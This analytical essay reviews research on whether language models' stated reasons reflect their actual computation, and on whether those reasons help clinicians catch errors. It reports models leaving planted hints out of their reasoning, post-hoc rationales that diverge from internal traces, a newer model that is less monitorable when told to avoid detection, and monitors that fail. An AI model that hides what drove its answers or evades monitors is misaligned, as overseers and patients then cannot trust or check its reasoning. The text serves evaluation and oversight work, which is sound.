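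Babic and colleagues would make the duty to justify a prediction depend on the decision. They think it makes no sense to justify each prediction in high-speed financial trading, but that patients may have a right to a justification when medical care is scarce. For decisions in between, they suggest giving a justification only to people who apply for one.

Requests for review will catch few errors if patients don't know anything is wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients with low scores will develop kidney failure. If one patient in ten asks for a review, and those 20 are no more likely to ask than the rest, doctors will see only about two of them. Patients who don't know the hospital has scored them cannot ask.

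For the other 18, the hospital can explain only its decision to act on low scores without review. To justify that decision, it needs to know how often low scores are wrong, which patients the errors affect and whether the tool still works as well as it did in the test. This is all evidence about the system, so a hospital that attaches its standards to the decision still has to set standards for testing the tool.

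## Whether the reasons a language model reports are the ones behind its answer

The hospital cannot tell whether the language model's reasons are faithful by reading them or by following the patients' outcomes. Many researchers still assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues, who reject this assumption, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using a chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

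Most tests of whether a model reports the reasons behind its answer use a version of the same experiment. Researchers give the model a reason to change its answer, then check whether its explanation mentions that reason.

### How the hint test works

The researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they count the case as influenced and check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. They set aside cases where the model kept its answer or switched to some other option. The result is a rate:

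faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

The hospital could run the same test. Suppose it takes 500 old records that the model flagged, adds a line to each saying that a nurse thinks the patient is fine, and runs the model again. The model withdraws its alert in 60 cases, and its new paragraph mentions the nurse in 24 of them, so the rate is 40 per cent. In the other 36 cases, a doctor would read a medical argument for a verdict that apparently depended on the nurse's opinion.

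The two versions of each record differ only in the nurse's opinion, so the hospital knows one real cause of the new verdict and can look for it in the paragraph. But the 40 per cent is approximate, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. If the model would have withdrawn ten of the 60 alerts anyway, the nurse's opinion changed only about 50 verdicts, and the true rate could be as high as 24 out of 50, or 48 per cent. The hospital can estimate how many alerts the model would have withdrawn anyway by rerunning the original records.

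A high rate would not show that the paragraphs are faithful in general. The test checks for one planted cause, and a paragraph that mentions the nurse may still be wrong about everything else that led to the answer. It also provides no evidence about hints the model ignored. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are swayed by planted hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as saying in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

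### Results from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models questions with a feature that favoured one answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that people have made too much of such findings, but it also explains why they matter. On the simplest picture, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. If two versions of a question produce similar reasoning but different answers, something in the question must affect the answer by another route.

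Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before every answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a doctor should not treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

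Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He put 498 questions from two collections of exam questions to every model, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which made 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text and changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs in which he used them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the reasoning in these 10,276 runs and found that it acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

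Young also scored the same cases by a second method. It searched the reasoning for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave quite different results:

| What the hint told the model | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
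| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of it. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C, its response passes the phrase search but may fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. The same problem would arise at the hospital if a paragraph mentioned the nurse's opinion in passing and then gave rising potassium as its reason.

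Young's figures don't really support his view that the ranking of the models is stable even though the rates are not. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. His rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is also nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. So a hospital should not choose between two products because one supplier reports a faithfulness rate of 75 per cent and another 60, unless both used the same hints and the same judge. It can be more confident that the problem is widespread, since every model left out some of the hints under both methods.

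### What the final answer leaves out

Many products hide or shorten the chain of thought and show the user a separate explanation with the final answer, so the paragraph a doctor reads may be that explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young 2026), a companion study of the same 12 models, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent.

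One of his examples is a medical question about diabetes and urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. But the hint favoured another option, that mineral deposits are less likely to build up on the catheters of diabetic patients. The model chose that option, and its final answer gave the reason that diabetics produce more dilute urine, with a lower concentration of minerals. This argument did not appear in the chain of thought. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have read a plausible explanation, with no sign that the chain of thought had earlier supported a different answer.

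The 55.4 per cent probably overstates how often readers would be misled in this way. In the models that left out the hint most often, the final answer was usually just a letter, such as "C", which omits the hint but gives no false reason. The keywords are also crude. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long, but are less likely to in a short answer. Still, a hospital that wants to check the model's reasons should ask the supplier for the chain of thought, because in this study it contained far more evidence of the hints than the final answers did.

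### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly treats omissions as false statements. A model's computation is spread over millions of numbers at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that had failed the hint test, many cases passed, including more than half in some models. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given room to write more.

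This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception, but it helps the doctor less, because the hint test only counts omissions of information that changed the answer. It matters little if a paragraph leaves out that the patient's sodium was normal. But if it leaves out the nurse's opinion, and the model would have raised an alert without that opinion, the doctor is missing the fact she most needed. The paragraph may be accurate and still mislead her about when to trust the model.

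Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of the question. Young describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model was not relying on it. The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, so a hospital can't assume that results for exam questions will hold for kidney patients.

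### Four properties of reported reasoning

Even if the hospital knew that its model's paragraphs were faithful, staff might still fail to spot a bad verdict by reading them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties that people tend to run together:

- Reasoning is visible if an observer can see some version of it. This says nothing about whether it is accurate or useful.
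- A reasoning step is mechanistically faithful if its content reflects the internal computation that produced the output. The model must represent that content internally, and the representation must contribute to the output.
- A behaviour is mechanistically localizable if researchers can find a small part of the model that controls it, so that changing this part changes the behaviour in a predictable way.
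- A behaviour is monitorable if a particular kind of monitor, human or automatic, can detect it in new cases from the reasoning or the output better than a simple baseline would.

A paragraph is visible if it appears on the doctor's screen. It is faithful about creatinine if the model used creatinine to reach its verdict. If the hospital wants to know when the model relies on the ward, and a nurse can tell by reading the paragraphs, then that reliance is monitorable by her, though perhaps not by a busier colleague.

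Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property does not establish the others. They propose a standard for reporting which property a test has established.

### Checking a stated reason against the computation

In their first case study, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, to check 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They wanted to know whether the steps it wrote down, such as identifying a flaw, corresponded to anything inside the model.

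As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether the model's written analysis contained a given step. The probes did well, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model was rereading its analysis, and a classifier that saw only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected only what was in the text.

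Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the model. A probe finds a direction in the model's activations, and the further the activations lie along it, the more likely they are to accompany the step. The researchers fixed the activations at their average along the direction for "identifies a flaw" and had the model analyse 59 pieces of code again. Its verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they did the same with five random directions. Fixing the activations along the flaw direction also removed the flaw-identifying step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it.

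The part of the model associated with the written step seems to have had some influence on the verdict, as one would expect if the step were faithful. The evidence is fairly weak, because disturbing the model at random changed up to 11 verdicts, and the chance of a result as large as 15 without any real effect was about 5 per cent. The method is still important because it tests something the hint test cannot. For the kidney model, researchers could find the direction that represents rising creatinine and suppress it without changing the patient's record. If the verdict stayed the same and the paragraph still gave creatinine as the reason, they would have good reason to doubt the paragraph.

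In 2025, Anthropic used a more detailed method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing which internal features contributed to which others as the model produced an answer. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, reports that the researchers found cases in which the model gave a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer, but the trace showed that it had reached the answer differently. Nothing in the text revealed the difference, even though the requests were ordinary and nobody had tried to make the model deceptive. These cases don't show how common the problem is, and a hospital couldn't repeat the work itself because suppliers rarely give customers access to a model's activations.

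### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

Li and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could tell good security analyses from bad ones. For each of 59 new cases, they gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the correct answer, and the reasoning and final answer of the model being judged. The jury had to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53 per cent of the time.

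The gap is only about six of the 59 cases, so the jury may not be worse than that crude rule, but there is no sign that it is better. Its main fault was leniency, as it gave a better label to 12 of the 16 analyses that humans had marked incorrect. For example, it accepted a coherent but technically wrong argument that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was not impossible.

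If the hospital used a second language model to check the first one's paragraphs and it missed most of the errors, the second model might not be good enough to judge them, though the hospital might conclude that the paragraphs were unfaithful. Making the first model write longer or more candid paragraphs would not make the second a better judge.

The second case study again used a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 exam questions in several versions. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the wrong answer when the professor supposedly endorsed it. They then gave a monitor 22 cases, half of them switches, along with the model's reasoning and the correct answers. The monitor classified all 22 correctly.

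Anyone with the answer key could have matched the monitor's score of 22 out of 22 without reading the model's reasoning, because in this set every switched answer was the one the hint suggested and every other answer was correct. A perfect score on 22 cases is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 85 per cent. Li and colleagues then tried seven ways of finding the part of the model through which the professor's opinion took effect. In each, they copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and checked whether the correct answer returned. None identified a small part of the model that controlled the switch.

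The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73 per cent of the cases the researchers selected, but they could not establish that these mentions reflected how the hint had worked inside the model. They note that failing to find a mechanism does not show that none exists, or that the reasoning was unfaithful. A university could use such a monitor to flag answers that a false appeal to authority had changed, but it would not be justified in showing students the reasoning as a record of how the model reached those answers.

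### Explanations that help people predict the model

Hatherley and colleagues defended post hoc explanations partly because they can help a doctor predict how a system's output would change. Mayne and colleagues measured whether language models' own explanations do this. They showed a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and had it guess how the first model would answer a similar question. The predictor made its guess once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

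gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 times out of 100 without explanations and 86 times with them, the explanations have removed 6 of its 20 errors, a gain of 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from real datasets on topics such as heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence, and the two people in a pair usually differed in at most two characteristics. Explanations helped predict the answers of every model, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. At least for ordinary use, this is better evidence for reported reasons than a low score on the hint test is against them, because the questions contained no planted hints. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026)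 reports a similar experiment with human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

It is less clear that the explanations helped because they reported what had happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That may be right, but another model's guess provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictor therefore mostly learned what a sensible explanation of the answer would be, and a doctor might learn nearly as much from a colleague's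 opinion of why the model flagged a patient.

Explanations helped on average, but for between 5 and 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas like this one produced the smallest gain of any subject, 6 per cent, while the diabetes questions produced the largest, 43 per cent. The diabetes result is encouraging for the kidney model, though the diabetes data consisted of a few tidy measurements, unlike a real patient record.

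### Reasoning that the task requires

A model may leave a hint such as "The answer is C" out of its written reasoning simply because it can use the hint without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested this explanation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions in Anthropic's earlier tests with mathematics problems whose answers the model could not guess, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A model that solved one of these after receiving a clue had almost certainly used the clue.

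METR then wrote 131 harder clues, some of which required arithmetic or solving a riddle. It also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, so that reasoning counted as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed all the main steps of working it out. If the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, a model meets this definition by multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7 to get 23, even if it never says where the expression came from.

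METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the model may have failed this test. It also built an automatic detector, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue. This caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the models often used without acknowledging them. So reasoning that is unfaithful by the strict standard can still reveal what a monitor is looking for.

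Those rates would be less impressive where the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about one flag in five would be right. Wu and Zhang's face classifier has the same problem, since most of the people it flagged would be innocent. The tests covered only three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often. On the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with hard clues.

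The hospital can check whether METR's result is likely to apply to its own model by running the 100 test cases again and asking for verdicts with no reasoning beforehand. If the number of correct verdicts fell from 90 to 70, the model would need the reasoning for many of its verdicts, and the text would probably contain steps that mattered. If the model still got 90 right, it could apparently reach its verdicts without the written reasoning, and the hospital would have much less reason to think that the written steps produced them.

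### A newer model that is harder to monitor

Results for one model may not hold for the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model's reasoning was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A more detailed OpenAI report called the fall in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

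OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. A hospital's kidney model isn't given that instruction, so the findings don't show that its paragraphs would be less accurate if the supplier switched to Astra. But the trend concerns OpenAI enough that it wants ways to check its models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

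The design of future models may make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and so allow more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps. If they are right, METR's favourable result would no longer have a basis, because models could do hard reasoning without writing it down. The hospital would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the underlying model, even if the new paragraphs read exactly like the old ones.

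## Whether reported reasons help people catch mistakes

A stated reason prevents a mistake only if somebody reads it, sees that it does not support the verdict, and acts on that. An unfaithful reason can still help if it tends to be unconvincing when the verdict is wrong. Even faithful reasons are useless if doctors accept them whether or not they support the verdict. So the hospital also needs to know how its doctors respond to the reasons they read.

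### Two pass rates

Suppose the language model gives 1,000 verdicts and 900 are right. A doctor reads the reasons for each verdict and passes or fails them. She passes the reasons for 95 per cent of the right verdicts and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Reasons pass | Reasons fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The chance that the verdict is right rises from 90 per cent to about 98 per cent (855 out of 875) if the reasons pass, and drops to 36 per cent (45 out of 125) if they fail.

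Now suppose the model writes so persuasively that she also passes 95 of the 100 wrong verdicts. Then 855 of the 950 verdicts she passes are right, and so are 45 of the 50 she fails. Both rates are 90 per cent, so she separates right verdicts from wrong ones no better than if she had failed one paragraph in 20 at random.

In general, if p is the share of verdicts that are right, a the pass rate for right verdicts and b the pass rate for wrong ones, then

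P(right | pass) = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

When a and b are equal, they cancel out and the answer is p, which the doctor knew before she read the reasons. How much the reasons help her therefore depends on the gap between a and b. The rate b measures overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

What she should do when a verdict's reasons fail also depends on how rare mistakes are. If she reverses every such verdict, she corrects 80 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so 935 verdicts end up right. If the model had been right 990 times instead, then at the same pass rates she would correct eight mistakes and make about 50 new ones. With a model that accurate, she should order another test when the reasons fail instead of reversing the verdict.

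A doctor who sees only a score can still decide whether to accept it by comparing it with her own examination. In the earlier example, doctors accepted 97 per cent of the score tool's right verdicts and 88 per cent of its wrong ones. They accepted 98 per cent of the language model's right verdicts and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. Reasons help people catch mistakes if they widen the gap between the shares of right and wrong outputs that people accept, so a good experiment shows people both kinds of output, with and without reasons.

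Many experiments don't test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment used only cases in which the advice was correct. Anyone who agreed with all of it would have had a perfect score, so the result tells us only about whether explanations help people accept correct advice.

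### Moral advice with and without an argument

People may ignore the reasons and respond only to the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 people. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each person read advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some read the advice with ChatGPT's argument for it, and others read only the advice. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT in some cases and to an unnamed moral advisor in others.

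| Source named | Advice | Thought pushing was right, with argument | Thought pushing was right, without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | For | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | For | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Against | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of more than 40 percentage points in every comparison. People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were not detectably more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcomed any way out of the dilemma and afterwards persuaded themselves that the advice made sense.

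The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can measure influence but not whether anyone caught a mistake. A doctor is also better placed than these participants, because she can compare the model's argument with blood tests. But the result is a reason not to treat doctors' ratings of how plausible the paragraphs are as evidence that the paragraphs affect decisions.

A longer conversation can have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral the behaviour was fell from about 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing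 than one that avoided moral topics. The researchers did not test a chatbot that only stated its opinion, so the reasons may not have caused the change.

### Good arguments for false answers

The evidence that reasons can increase overreliance is stronger for questions with a right answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could change their answer. About half of these labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, and another also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model. To get reasons for wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the words "This is TRUE because" for false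 statements and "This is FALSE because" for true ones.

Written reasons made the system's wrong answers more persuasive, which in the hospital's terms means they raised b. When the system called a false headline true, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the system gave a reason. When it called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with a reason.

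Danry and colleagues also found that reasons for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than reasons for correct verdicts did. The comparison is not quite fair, because many people's first ratings were presumably already on the right side, which left less room to move toward a correct verdict. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who gives a true headline 4.5 can move up by only half a point, but can move down by three and a half. The larger change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were more likely to accept wrong verdicts than correct ones, which would make reading the reasons worse than useless.

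Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better at resisting the false reasons. Participants who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a reason for them. So a specialist's confidence in her knowledge may be a poor guide to whether she needs help, although the researchers did not test what participants knew.

The experiment shows the effect of well-chosen false arguments. The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and selected from them, so the ones participants read were probably better than those a model would write by accident. The researchers also checked the explanations themselves and may have made mistakes. Their table of examples lists it as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, and labels as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange.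 Unless this is only an error in the table, the researchers accepted a plausible reason for a false answer.

Later experiments on language models come closer to ordinary use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. This can improve decisions without helping anyone spot a mistake. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time. Without reasons, doctors accept 80 per cent of its right verdicts and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and reasons raise both figures by ten percentage points. Out of 1,000 verdicts, doctors then accept 90 more right ones and ten more wrong ones. Patients are better off overall, but the hospital could have got the same result by telling doctors to follow the model more often.

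Warnings may instead make people rely on a model too little. In a second experiment described there, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but generally did not make people better at relying on the model when they should, presumably because they also rejected more good advice. In some versions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the model's advice.

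### Clinicians and heatmaps

The best-known medical experiment, a randomised study published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, tested both right and wrong advice on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Each then saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for another three. About half also saw explanations. These were heatmaps of the chest X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

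| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps may have reduced the damage from the biased model by about two points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A benefit of seven points would have undone more than half of the damage, so the study does not show that the heatmaps were useless. They were not an adequate safeguard, though, because even with them clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than with no model.

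A smaller study also found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmap, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) report in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that clinicians seem less able to find and correct major errors when they use models that emphasise explainability, perhaps because they have too much information to take in.

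A written explanation might help a doctor catch mistakes more than a heatmap does, because she can check a claim such as "creatinine rose over three tests." But it might also persuade her more when the AI's conclusion is wrong, and we cannot tell from the heatmap studies which effect is larger.

### What happens to accurate advice without reasons

Doctors might still make poor use of a bare score, because people often reject accurate advice. Fake hotel reviews are a popular test of this because people are bad at spotting them. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), an earlier study found that people working alone got at most 62 per cent right, while a fairly simple program got about 87 per cent. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people judged reviews, saw an AI system's advice, and then decided again. Buijsman reports that the system was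 86 per cent accurate, and that people scored 55.5 per cent without it and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The system was right about 30 percentage points more often than the participants. If they switched to the system's answer in 28 per cent of disagreements, whether or not it was right, their score should have risen by about 0.28 × 30.5, or 8.5 points. Perhaps they switched mostly when the system was wrong, or the system did worse on the reviews they saw, or the two scores came from different groups. The 72 per cent figure more clearly shows that people who were only slightly better than a coin toss usually preferred their own answer to the system's.

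Telling people how accurate a system is may not much change how often they agree with it. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman also describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

People may also stop checking a system because it is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, so a worker checks only when she is unsure enough about the answer. Suppose that a doctor checks a verdict only if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent, and that checking always reveals the right answer. If the system is right in 85 per cent of cases, she checks every verdict and makes no mistakes, but if it is right in 92 per cent, she checks none and makes eight mistakes in every 100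 cases. Real checks are less reliable, so in practice the more accurate system is less likely to lead to worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and picked the candidates with good mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which candidates the recruiters should pick. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate it was. The figures below are approximate because they come from his statistical model of the last 32 applications.

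| System | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

This study is weak evidence that people do worse with a more accurate system, though writers often cite it for that claim. Recruiters with the 85 per cent system and those with the 75 per cent system differed by one percentage point in right decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Those with the 85 per cent system spent about 11 seconds less on each application. They did worse by a margin close to statistical significance only on a score that also counted how confident they were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Neither group did worse than the recruiters without AI.

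Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate. He notes that the two groups read different descriptions of the system's performance ("well" and "very well", for example) as well as different percentages, and nobody knows which words mattered. He also thinks the comparison with the system on its own is more important. Without the recruiters, the 85 per cent system would have made about 11 more correct decisions per 100.

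Dell'Acqua's figures can also be used to estimate the two pass rates. A recruiter decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. For the 85 per cent system, let x be the share of all recommendations that were right and that recruiters followed. They followed 73.9 per cent of the recommendations and made the right decision in 74.4 per cent of cases, so

x + [0.15 − (0.739 − x)] = 0.744

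which gives x = 0.67. They therefore followed about 78 per cent of the right recommendations and 48 per cent of the wrong ones. That is a gap of 30 points, from people who had only the application to compare with the advice.

The same calculation for the 75 per cent system gives 69 per cent and 5 per cent, which is hard to believe. If recruiters had ignored that system and made independent errors, they would have agreed with it about 61 per cent of the time by chance, but those who used it agreed only 53 per cent of the time. This odd result is another reason not to rely on the comparison between the two systems.

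The perfect system provides clearer evidence that people can fail to benefit from accurate recommendations. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the system was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but they still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake. Recruiters with more experience gained less from the system than those with little.

No group in the experiment saw reasons, so nobody knows whether reasons would have persuaded the recruiters to follow the perfect system, or to follow the 85 per cent system when it was wrong. The results therefore don't show that the recruiters needed reasons, although Buijsman uses results like these to argue that accuracy alone does not justify an opaque system.

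### When a reason is easier to check than the answer

Explanations do sometimes reduce overreliance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that Danry and colleagues cite. If people skip checks because checking takes effort, as in Dell'Acqua's model, a reason should help when it makes checking easier. For example, seeing whether a route drawn on a maze runs through a wall is quicker than finding the route.

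A doctor can quickly check some of the language model's reasons. If the reason given is that creatinine rose from 90 to 150 in three tests, she can confirm it from the record in seconds. If the reason is that the overall picture suggests early kidney damage, she can check it only by making the diagnosis herself. A busy doctor will probably accept the second kind of reason without checking it, and if she does, the explanation makes the verdict more persuasive but no easier to test.

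She also has to ask whether the reason supports the verdict, since a tiny rise in creatinine means little. Danry and colleagues found that people can do this to some extent. Participants' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict than when it did. One of GPT-3's explanations supported a headline about the television channel Newsmax's expansion plans on the grounds that the channel had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager, which could be true whether or not it was expanding. But for true headlines that the system called false, illogical reasons made no clear difference to belief.

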